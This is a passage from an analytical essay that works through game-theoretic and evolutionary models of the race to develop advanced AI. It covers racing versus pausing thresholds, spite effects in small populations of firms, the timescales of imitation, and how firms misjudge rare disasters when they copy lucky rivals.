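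The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B, its benefit from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace still comes first with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control of the AI or war between great powers.

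Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. At a cost of 10, a country earns these amounts on average:

| c = 10 | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Country accelerates | 66 | 50 |

Accelerating pays more whatever the rival does, so both accelerate and earn 50 where they could have had 60. Raising the cost to 40 changes the game:

| c = 40 | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
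|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | 60 | 4 |
| Country accelerates | 36 | 20 |

Now a country prefers the baseline pace if its rival does the same, and there are two equilibria. The game changes when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating against a slower rival, which is 0.2 × 80 = 16 in this example. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16 and a coordination game when it is above 16.

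The pattern is the same as in the baseline race. A country should hold back if it is more than 16/c confident that its rival will too, where c is the cost. That threshold is 80% when c is 20 and 40% when c is 40. Acceleration stays risk-dominant until c reaches 32. When c is between 16 and 32, a large population of imitators playing this game would accelerate, but two countries that trusted each other could both hold back.

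#### What repetition adds

Countries can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and until then both countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country must choose one pace and stick to it, and the cost is 10, acceleration has an advantage of 16 − 10 = 6 when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, ordinary returns must be 0.67 higher per round at the baseline pace to outweigh this advantage. If the chance is 50%, they must be 6 higher, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner.

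Countries that can react to each other do better. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. A country that breaks the agreement gains only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Ignoring interim returns for simplicity, a 10% chance of arrival per round makes the expected gain 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, so any loss from disaster above 1.6 sustains the agreement, compared with 16 in the one-shot game.

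All of this depends on the rival noticing the breach quickly. If the rival takes ten rounds to notice, AGI has a 65% chance of arriving in the meantime, and the required cost rises to 10.4. Abraham and colleagues therefore put much of their emphasis on verification.

The calculation is also more favourable to cooperation than the baseline race, where a first-round lead is permanent and retaliation comes too late. In the RAND model, every round is a new lottery, so a country that accelerated last year has no head start this year. Real AI programmes accumulate chips, data and trained staff, so a real race probably falls somewhere between the two models.

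#### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous loss from disaster may not slow the race. In his model, two players can deploy AGI worth V at an investment cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose D, whoever deployed it. The follower keeps a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

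A player would rather lead than follow when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). This threshold does not depend on the size of the disaster, D, because the leader and the follower face the same expected loss from it. The leader expects to gain from deploying only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss.

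If investment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, and the follower gets nothing, players race to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5. Deployment is worthwhile only above 37.5 if a disaster costs 100, and only above 262.5 if it costs 1,000. Players still race at 12.5 in both cases, so the range of AGI values at which they race even though deployment isn't worthwhile widens as the disaster gets worse.

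Tan's case for this conclusion assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys. The same cancellation appears in the right-hand column of the RAND tables, where the rival accelerates. There a country suffers the same harm from disaster, c, whether or not it accelerates, and it loses 16 by holding back at either value of c. In the left-hand column the rival holds back, and c matters a great deal. Tan explains the difference by timing, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start racing, while he describes a race already under way. The two models therefore agree on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, but not on whether the rival is certain to race.

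The cancellation also holds only if a second careless competitor adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that c stays the same whether one country accelerates or both, and that changing this would change the game. In the example, if the expected cost were more than 16 higher when both countries accelerated than when only one did, each would prefer to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

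Tan finds that either liability for unsafe deployment or sharing the prize can eliminate the suicide region. With a disaster cost of 100, giving the follower 40% of the value raises both thresholds to 62.5, leaving no gap between them.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If each player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, leading also seems to lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. With the same figures, that reduction is worth 10, which cancels the investment cost and lowers the threshold for deployment to zero. Tan calls this added value the saviour premium, and it is largest for the players who fear disaster most.

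### Firms that can slow down and watch each other

Players choose once in all of these models except the repeated RAND game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to full speed, and each firm sees the other's progress. Capability accumulates, so a lead lasts until the rival catches up.

Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard rate is its likelihood per unit of time. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

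Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which the leading firm keeps to the speed of safety research. For a constant hazard rate, the results are:

| Hazard rate | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together. If their loss from the danger is smaller than this, both prefer to race. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that a firm gets from its own speed when its rival races regardless. If the loss is larger than this, the leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races, because the danger depends on the leader's capability and slowing down reduces it. In the baseline race, a firm cannot gain this way.

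With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger grows as the firms pull further ahead of safety, and its overall effect matches a constant rate of 0.9. A small leader faces a rival that will never stop racing. The leader gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%, although both firms would do better if both slowed down.

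Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Secrecy works against it, because a firm that can hide its internal models until it deploys them can build up a lead before the rival reacts. With a constant hazard rate of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, the agreement to pace survives only if the hidden period is shorter than about 0.27 units of time, a fifth of the average wait for a disaster once a firm leaves the safe path and races. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives a hidden period of any length.

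The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. Below the lower cutoff they race willingly, and the model leaves out harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms with any concern for wider losses would find it easier to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the danger each firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize.

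### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, argues that an agreement to pause is an equilibrium if the chance of doom is high enough. Public debate often treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which any agreement to stop would collapse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. But if the rival has paused, building superintelligence alone brings either victory or doom, while pausing as well keeps things as they are. If doom would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, building is worse than pausing once the chance of doom exceeds 10%, and this threshold falls to 1% if doom would be 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side gains by breaking an agreement to pause.

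The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this calculation, because a rival who has paused cannot win. So the prospect of a terrible Chinese or American victory doesn't by itself make agreement impossible, contrary to what some people argue. But this reasoning doesn't help a government that suspects its rival of carrying on in secret.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's interest. Two states each decide whether to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its creation. The cost of this disaster, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. The model also includes the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and a measure of how uncertain the outcome of the race is. Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched states:

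| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

For values between the two figures in each row, both outcomes are equilibria and the states need to trust each other. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier to sustain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that disaster was never worse than losing to a hated rival, which excluded disasters this bad.

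Unequal states can fall into a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. With a lead of 0.2 on their scale, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader prefers to pause once C is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The laggard prefers to race until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which gives the laggard a chance to win.

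The "pause" in this model is more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the race and gets superintelligence without any risk. A government that gave up superintelligence for decades would not get that payoff. The result is therefore better evidence for a slower, safer race than for a ban.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches more pessimistic conclusions. It starts with a game between the United States and China in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but each side's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes existential risks that build up over time. Repeated play helped the two countries in the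 model by Abraham and colleagues but worsens the rivalry in Root's, so it does not favour cooperation in every strategic model.

### What the strategic models take for granted

Strategic players need to know more than imitators do, and these models mostly assume that they have this knowledge. Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation that their model gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks. Nobody knows the real setback probability. A company that puts it at 0.8 and a rival that puts it at 0.2 expect different payoffs from the same race, and the cautious company may not know what its rival believes. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise the danger, but the polls they cite cover only Americans, and a mutual pause also depends on what Chinese leaders think.

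Treating a state as a single actor is another simplification. In the RAND model, a government sets the pace and its companies follow. Roussel and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and give the example of an American president who faces an election every four years and may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. An agreement that is an equilibrium between two countries can still fail if a company, ministry or successor government has different payoffs. Almost all of these models also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

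An evolutionary model with rare mutation gives one prediction for each set of parameters, though that prediction may be wrong. The strategic models often have both restraint and racing as equilibria and don't determine which will occur. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms base their decisions on the full history of the race, they find still more possible outcomes. For some parameter values, two firms that take turns developing dangerously while the other waits can both earn more than they would by pacing.

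## What changes when the population is five firms instead of a hundred?

Shrinking the population while keeping the copying rule changes the baseline model less than replacing imitators with planners. Han and colleagues ran the model with 100 developers throughout, so the figures for smaller populations here are new calculations from their payoffs and copying rule. These calculations assume a speed factor of 1.5 and, unless otherwise stated, use the simplified payoffs, which leave out market income.

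### A higher threshold for safety

In the long run, imitators favour the strategy with the higher payoff summed over every possible mix of safe and unsafe developers. If k developers are safe, a safe developer has k − 1 safe rivals, because it doesn't race against itself, while an unsafe developer has k. This difference hardly matters among 100 developers, but with five, each developer has only four rivals, so an unsafe developer is always 25 percentage points more likely than a safe one to meet a safe rival.

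Over all the mixes, the safe payoffs add up to (Z − 2)/2 and the unsafe payoffs to (1 − p_r)s(3Z − 2)/2. Safety therefore prevails when

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/((3Z − 2)s).

In a very large population, this becomes the baseline threshold of 1 − 1/(3s). In smaller populations it is higher:

| Population size (Z) | Safety prevails above a setback probability of |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
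| 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

Including market income lowers each of these figures by about 0.01. The bottom of the dilemma zone stays at 0.33 for every population size, because it depends only on the comparison between a population where everyone is safe and one where everyone is unsafe. At a setback probability of 0.82, the baseline prediction is that developers will learn to be safe without regulation. With five developers, the same model places that probability in the dilemma zone, where the advice is to regulate.

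The formula is a special case of a result by Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. They proved that the condition holds for any selection intensity and mutation rate, provided that payoffs from different rivals add up and that copying depends only on payoff differences. The higher threshold therefore doesn't depend on assuming rare mutation. They also showed that the correction for small populations disappears if players can play against themselves, which confirms that the correction arises entirely because a firm can't be its own rival.

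The smaller the population, the more the evolutionary model's results differ from those of an ordinary game between a few players. Two strategic players can both stay safe whenever the probability of a setback is above 0.67. Imitators settle on safety only when that probability reaches 0.78 in a population of 100, or 0.85 in a population of five. Two firms that copy only each other never settle on safety at any probability below 1.

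The threshold is also much less sharp in a small population. Five developers pass through four mixed states between the two uniform ones, instead of 99, so payoff differences have less chance to accumulate. At a selection intensity of 0.1, the setback probability has to rise by less than one percentage point to move 100 developers from 99% unsafe to 99% safe, but from about 0.75 to 0.94 to do the same with five. The 0.85 in the table is the point where five developers spend half their time in each uniform state, so a regulator shouldn't expect behaviour to change abruptly there.

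### The spite effect

Suppose the setback probability is 0.7 and five safe developers earn 1 each. If one of them starts cutting corners on safety, its payoff falls to 0.9, so a strategic player would regret the switch. But each of the other four now has an unsafe developer among its four rivals and earns only 0.75. The unsafe developer is now the most successful of the five, and the others tend to copy it. Once all five are unsafe, each earns 0.45.

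Among 100 developers, the same switch would leave the others with 0.99 each. The unsafe developer would do worse than they did, so its strategy could spread only by luck.

Biologists call this kind of behaviour spite. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, defines it as harming oneself in order to harm another individual more. Imitation can produce spite without that intention, because imitators copy whoever earns more than they do, and a firm can out-earn others either by raising its own payoff or by lowering everyone else's. In a population of five, a lone unsafe developer out-earns the rest at any setback probability below 0.75. Between 0.67 and 0.75, it does so even though switching to unsafe development has lowered its own payoff.

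Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that spite is a general feature of evolution in finite populations and grows stronger as the population shrinks. By his definition, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a lone player who abandons it earns no more than the average payoff of the others. In an infinite population, one player's switch can't affect that average, so only the player's own payoff matters.

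The following year, Schaffer (1989) applied the idea to companies in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*. The economist Milton Friedman had conjectured that firms which survive competition behave as if they maximise profit. Schaffer replied that this need not be true of firms with market power, because such a firm can give up some profit and still become more likely to survive than its competitors if its decision hurts them more.

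A Cournot market with five firms shows how large this effect can be. In such a market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 10 units and earns 100. The table shows what happens as firms switch from 10 units to 12.

| Firms producing 12 | Price | Profit from producing 10 | Profit from producing 12 |
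|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 48 | 80 | 96 |
| 3 | 44 | 40 | 48 |
| 5 | 40 | – | 0 |

The first firm to expand loses 4, but its rivals lose 20 each. At every later step, larger producers earn more than smaller ones, so imitators keep expanding until nobody makes a profit. If one firm then returned to producing 10, it would earn 20, but the other four would earn 24 each, so no one would copy it.

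Vega-Redondo (1997) established the general result in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. When firms in a Cournot market imitate the most successful firm, the price in the long run equals the cost of producing one more unit. Spite benefits buyers here because they pay less. In an AI race, it would lead firms to give up their safety precautions.

#### Who compares themselves with whom

Spite is weaker if firms also compare themselves with firms their decisions don't affect. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, modelled an economy of separate Cournot markets. If each market has N firms and all Z firms in the economy compare results, the profit margin is (Z − N)/(Z − 1) of its level in Nash equilibrium, for a given sensitivity of demand to price. With two firms per market, the fraction is 99% if there are 100 firms in total, 80% if there are six, and zero if there are only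 two.

The 98 developers outside each race in the baseline model also provide a standard of comparison that a single cheat can't lower. Five AI companies that compared themselves only with one another would have no such standard. If they also compared themselves with cloud providers or drug companies, cutting corners might look less successful, although it's unclear how a strategy from another industry would carry over to AI.

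Researchers have found similar effects in games that resemble a race more closely than Cournot markets do. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega-Redondo's result to several other games, including contests where players spend resources to win a prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that players in finite populations are more likely than Nash players to enter a costly contest, and that they put more effort into it. Ireland studied contests where everyone pays and only the highest spender wins. In his evolutionary solution, the players' total spending is, on average, more than the prize is worth. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's definition to small groups of countries. In their model, countries reject some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium,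 and fight instead.

Damage to rivals can also promote unsafe development in a population of 100. Han and colleagues tried a version of their model where a setback wipes out the earnings of the unsafe developer's rival as well as its own. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe developer that loses the race earns very little anyway. In a long race without detection, the setback probability needed for always being safe to beat always being unsafe rises from 0.64 to 0.74. The unsafe developer earns the same as before, and its strategy does better only because its rival earns less.

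#### Reasons to doubt the effect

In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved that the Cournot result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. Any outcome where all firms make the same choice then occurs some of the time in the long run. AI companies differ much more than that, but the original prediction still did well in the laboratory markets that Apesteguia and colleagues ran.

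Ireland also questions whether firms would copy a strategy that loses money. In his example, one of two firms in a market changes its strategy and loses 1, its direct rival loses 10, and two firms in another market earn 2 each. The first firm's −1 is better than the other three firms' average of −2, so its new strategy succeeds by Schaffer's definition. But the two profitable firms have little reason to copy a firm that lost money.

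Spite also depends on developers comparing only their current payoffs. In the race with a setback probability of 0.7, the developer that cut corners earns 0.9, down from 1 before it switched. Real companies keep accounts, so they could notice such a drop and switch back, but developers under the pairwise imitation rule have no memory of earlier payoffs.

### All five firms in one race

So far the five developers have met in pairs. The leading AI companies all compete with one another at once, which in the model means that the race size equals the population size. Suppose N = Z = 5 and the setback probability is 0.9. The prize is worth 100 per round to a safe winner and 150 to an unsafe one, before deducting for setbacks. Each firm then earns, on average:

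| Unsafe firms | A safe firm earns | An unsafe firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 5 | – | 3 |

The first firm to cut corners gives up a quarter of its payoff, and the other four lose all of theirs. Whenever safe and unsafe firms coexist, the safe ones earn nothing, so the unsafe ones earn more at any setback probability below 1. Market income makes little difference. With the multiplayer payoffs in Han and colleagues' supplement, unsafe firms earn more in every mixed population up to a setback probability of about 0.97, and unsafe development prevails in the long run up to 0.995.

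The general threshold for N developers in a race and Z in the population is

p_r > 1 − (Z − N)/(N × s × (Z × H_N − 1)),

where H_N is again 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. It gives these values:

| Developers in each race | Z = 100 | Z = 12 | Z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

When everyone is in the same race, Z − N is zero and the compliance zone disappears. The baseline conclusion that developers become safe on their own when the risk is very high therefore depends on some developers being outside the race. It is hard to say who these would be in frontier AI, where the Chinese companies are in the race too.

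At a setback probability of 0.9, the prediction for five firms reverses when they stop racing in pairs and all race together:

| | A lone unsafe firm converts the others | A lone safe firm converts the others | Time spent unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races in pairs | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| One race for all five | 70% | 3% | 96% |

These figures assume a selection intensity of 0.1, rare mutation, and only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies.

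Five strategic players who trusted one another would stay safe here, because none of them would give up 20 to earn 15. Imitators can't reason this way, because under their rule they compare 15 with zero.

The result also depends on a firm's payoff never falling below zero. If unsafe conduct carried an expected penalty of more than 15 per round, even a single unsafe firm would end up worse off than the safe firms it had beaten. Fines that large, or disaster liability greater than a firm's earnings, could therefore stop unsafe conduct from spreading by imitation.

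### How long is the long run?

A threshold shows which strategy prevails eventually but not how soon. Suppose the setback probability is 0.9 and developers race in pairs, so safety prevails in the long run with either 100 developers or five. Everyone starts out unsafe, and one developer tries being safe. The fixation formula of Han and colleagues gives the chance that its strategy takes over as

1 / (1 + the sum, over i from 1 to Z − 1, of e^(−β × S_i)),

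where S_i is the safe payoff minus the unsafe payoff, added up over the mixes with 1 to i safe developers. At a selection intensity of 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 14,200 with 100 developers and 1 in 6.6 with five. Including market income changes these to about 1 in 1,060 and 1 in 5.3.

The large population is much harder to convert to safety because safe developers earn less than unsafe ones while they are rare. They start to earn more once there are two of them in a population of five, but only once there are 19 in a population of 100, and safety has to spread that far by luck.

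If all firms start out unsafe and one of them tries a safe policy each year, the first successful attempt would take 6.6 years on average with five firms. The chance of a success within three years is 39%. With 100 firms, the average wait would be 14,200 years.

A successful takeover also takes time. With five firms it takes about 25 reviews on average, where a review means that one firm compares its payoff with another's and decides whether to copy the other firm's strategy. If every firm does this once a month, 25 reviews take five months. Formal safety policies change much more slowly. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models, in December 2023 and the second version 16 months later, in April 2025. If each firm reviewed its strategy every 16 months, a takeover would take almost seven years. Companies make many smaller decisions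 about safety between formal revisions, so the realistic figure probably lies between these two. Amodei considers six weeks a serious delay in the AI race, so even five months is a long time.

Taking the rare-mutation assumption literally makes the waits far longer. Antal and colleagues note that it requires a mutation rate well below 1/Z² per review, or 1 in 10,000 for a population of 100 and 1 in 25 for five. Suppose the rate is a tenth of that limit, half of all mutations are to safe development, and each firm reviews its strategy monthly. The average wait for a successful safe experiment is then about 55 years with five firms and 2.4 million years with 100. Antal and colleagues also point out that people tend to try new strategies fairly often. Actual waits should therefore be shorter. The same strategy would still be more common, but the population would often be mixed, and the percentages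 from the rare-mutation calculation would no longer apply.

#### What economists found about waiting times

Economists faced this problem when they first used evolution to choose between equilibria. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful strategies spread and random mutations continually disturb the process. The mutations rule out most equilibria as long-run predictions. When there are two strict equilibria, the process selects the one that takes more simultaneous mutations to leave.

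Apart from mutations, players in that model always move towards the strategy that earns more. A single safe experimenter among unsafe firms would therefore switch back, and the population can leave the all-unsafe state only if enough firms try safety at once. In the race with a setback probability of 0.9, that takes two firms out of five or 19 out of 100. If each firm has a 5% chance of trying safety in any period, at least two of five will do so together about once in 44 periods, and at least 19 of 100 about once in two million. Antal and colleagues describe how the waiting time generally grows exponentially with population size. Under the pairwise imitation rule, one experimenter can be enough, because firms sometimes copy a rival that earns less by mistake.

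Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that predicting behaviour over a limited period requires calculating how fast the system converges. He found that when members of a large population meet at random, history largely determines what they do. The baseline AI race has this structure, with 100 developers who are all equally likely to meet. If they start unsafe at a setback probability of 0.9, they will remain unsafe for any period a government cares about, even though they are in the compliance zone. The suggestion by Han and colleagues that a regulator could speed up learning in this zone then looks much more important than it did in their paper.

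The risk must be higher for five firms than for 100 before imitation makes them safe, which counts against one part of the baseline analysis. But five firms reach their long-run behaviour much sooner, which counts in favour of another part.

#### Percentages for a race that happens once

The stationary distribution also assumes that firms are equally likely to experiment in either direction. Pressure to win could easily make firms try cutting corners more often than they try extra caution. For five firms racing in pairs at a setback probability of 0.9, the population spends 7% of its time unsafe if both experiments are equally common. If firms tried cutting corners 14 times as often as they tried being safe, the figure would be about 50% with the same payoffs.

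Recent work still reports the long-run share of each strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han present the predictions of their 2026 model as a stationary distribution in a finite population. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares a language model's choices with an evolutionary benchmark that predicts 99.2% unsafe play at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. The paper cautions that the two are in different units, because the benchmark describes how common strategies become under selection and mutation while the experiment samples individual decisions. The same caution applies to a forecast for five companies. A prediction of 98% unsafe play in the long run doesn't mean a 98% chance of unsafe conduct next year, because next year's conduct depends heavily on what the companies are doing now.

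In the baseline model, developers compare payoffs that include the prize, which nobody receives until a race is over. For one firm's strategy to spread to the other four takes at least four switches, and each switch changes what everyone earns in the next race. A strategy therefore normally needs several completed races to take over, but a race for AI supremacy may happen only once.

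## Can firms copy success when failures are rare and payoffs come late?

Even if firms raced many times, they could never see the payoffs that developers compare in the baseline model. Han and colleagues multiply an unsafe developer's winnings by 1 − p_r, the probability of avoiding a setback, so each payoff is an average over races with and without one. With a setback probability of 0.6, the model assigns 60.5 per round to an unsafe developer that beats a safe one. In any actual race, that developer would earn about 151 per round if it avoided a setback and nothing if it didn't, and a rival would see only one of these results.

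### What five firms would see

Suppose all five leading firms are unsafe, and each independently has a 10% chance of a setback in a given race. The chance that none of them suffers one is 0.9^5, or 59%. Unsafe conduct then looks costless, and even after three races there is a 21% chance that nobody has seen a failure. A crowd would learn much faster:

| Setback probability | Chance that five firms see no failure | Chance that 100 firms see no failure |
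|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 17% | Almost zero |

With the baseline payoffs, a developer would lose nothing on average by overlooking a 10% risk. A setback takes away only what the developer has earned, and with a speed factor of 1.5, unsafe development has the higher average payoff when the risk is that low.

Real disasters can cost a company more than its earnings. Suppose a setback costs a developer its earnings plus another 30, on a scale where a safe developer earns 1 when everyone is safe. With a 10% risk, an unsafe developer then averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3 against a safe rival and −1.65 against an unsafe one. A safe developer earns 1 and 0 against those rivals, respectively, so safety is the dominant strategy, and imitators who compared averages would become safe.

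Suppose firms copy whichever of two firms earned more in the latest race. An unsafe firm earns more than a safe one 90% of the time, because nine in ten unsafe firms never have to pay for a disaster. If one of five firms is unsafe, there is an 89% chance that the other four will all become unsafe too. Liability for disasters can stop unsafe conduct from spreading among firms that compare average payoffs, but it is much less effective if they look only at recent results.

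### What theory says about copying single results

*Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) models a finite population in which each member has a random number of encounters, so two users of the same strategy can earn different amounts. "Temperature", a term from physics, is the inverse of selection intensity. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, it controls the balance between selection and chance. At a higher temperature, copying follows payoffs less closely. If this were luck's only effect in an AI race, the same strategy would still prevail, but less reliably.

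But luck in the race is lopsided, since only unsafe firms face setbacks, and this can change which strategy prevails. Take the baseline payoffs without the extra bill and a large population in which firms copy the higher earner from the latest race, tossing a coin if there is a tie. When a share x of firms is safe, an unsafe firm wins the comparison with probability

1 − p_r(1 + x)/2.

Over all the mixes from x = 0 to x = 1, the two strategies balance when the setback probability, p_r, is two-thirds. Safety prevails above that threshold. The speed factor does not affect it because these firms notice who won but not by how much. If firms compare average payoffs instead, the threshold is 0.78 for a speed factor of 1.5 and 0.93 for a speed factor of 5.

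So copying single results can favour either strategy, depending on the kind of risk. For a speed factor of 1.5:

| Risk | Prevails if firms copy averages | Prevails if firms copy the latest result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of losing all earnings | Unsafe | Safe |
| 10% chance of losing all earnings and owing 30 | Safe | Unsafe |

The second row is closer to the usual worry about advanced AI, which is a disaster that may be unlikely in any one project but would do damage far exceeding what the developer could earn.

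### People do copy lucky risk-takers

In the experiments in *Imitation and luck* (Offerman and Schotter, 2009), people made a risky decision after looking at the choices of others who had faced the same problem. The rule "imitate the most successful person" described their behaviour well, although it wasn't the best approach in any of the tasks. According to the 2007 version of the paper, participants saw their predecessors ranked by success and mostly chose to look at lucky risk-takers, although other predecessors could have taught them more about the problem.

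One task was a takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company without knowing its value. In the two versions of the game, copying winners pushed people towards riskier, higher bids. This made decisions worse in the version where buyers tend to bid too much, but improved them in the version where buyers tend to bid too little.

Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020), in *Copy Trading*, studied online platforms that let investors copy one another's trades automatically. Their 2018 discussion paper describes an experiment in which 176 students in Heidelberg chose among four assets, ranging from a fixed payment to a volatile asset that could crash to half its starting price. The students could first simulate the risky assets as often as they liked.

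Every student invested twice. Before the second investment, one group saw a ranking of what 80 earlier students had chosen and earned, and another group saw the ranking and could also copy someone on it with a click.

| Group | Students | Share choosing the riskiest asset the second time |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 80 | 32.5% |
| Ranking | 48 | 47.9% |
| Ranking and copying | 48 | 65% |

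The last figure counts students who copied someone whose first choice had been the riskiest asset. Seventeen of the 48 students copied someone, and 12 of those 17 chose the top earner. The students who had been most risk-averse in an earlier choice between lotteries were the most likely to copy.

The group that could copy nevertheless earned the most on average. The top earner had unexpectedly switched to a moderate asset for the second investment and done well, so most of the copiers were lucky too. Anyone judging copying by those results would have concluded that it works.

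People follow winners even when skill can't explain the winnings. *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* (Van Tilburg and Mahadevan, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people chose six times between a certain $1.10 and an even chance of $2 or nothing, which is worth $1 on average. Before choosing, each person saw the choices and earnings of a supposed earlier participant. The best and worst earners had made the same choices, five risky and one safe, and differed only in luck. People who saw the best earner then took the risky option 2.56 times on average, compared with 1.33 times for those who saw the worst.

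In a second experiment, 98 people could decide whose choices to look at. They showed some preference for winners, since about a third picked the best earner and 11% the worst, but most picked somebody average.

These participants were individuals playing for small sums, and nobody's choice affected anyone else's earnings. A company that trains frontier models has risk staff, a board and far more at stake. Still, the participants copied people who had been lucky even though they knew the odds, so a company may do the same despite its own risk estimates.

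### Failures that drop out of view

The worst earner in that experiment could at least be observed. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that organisations usually learn from a biased sample, because the organisations they can observe are the survivors of a process that eliminated many others.

Suppose ten cautious firms earn 1 each, while five of ten risky firms earn 1.5 each and the other five go bankrupt and earn nothing. The risky firms average 0.75, but a newcomer who studies only the firms still in business will find risky ones earning 1.5 and cautious ones earning 1. In the baseline model, a developer that suffers a setback stays in the population, so everyone can still learn from its failure.

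Statistical methods could correct for missing failures, but Denrell argues that psychological biases stop people from making the correction (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). With only five leading AI companies, a bankruptcy would be hard to miss. Survivorship bias is more likely to distort what these companies learn from smaller developers, or from projects that a rival quietly dropped.

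### Hidden effort and late rewards

To copy a strategy, a firm also has to know what it was. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) object in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that imitation models require individuals to share both their strategies and their payoffs, which is often unrealistic. People generally see what others do but not what they earn. The review cites experimental evidence that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices.

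AI companies may have the opposite problem, because they can see a rival's products and revenue fairly easily but not the tests it skipped. In Han and colleagues' model, developers still recognise and copy unsafe conduct even when the probability of detection is zero, meaning that outsiders never discover it.

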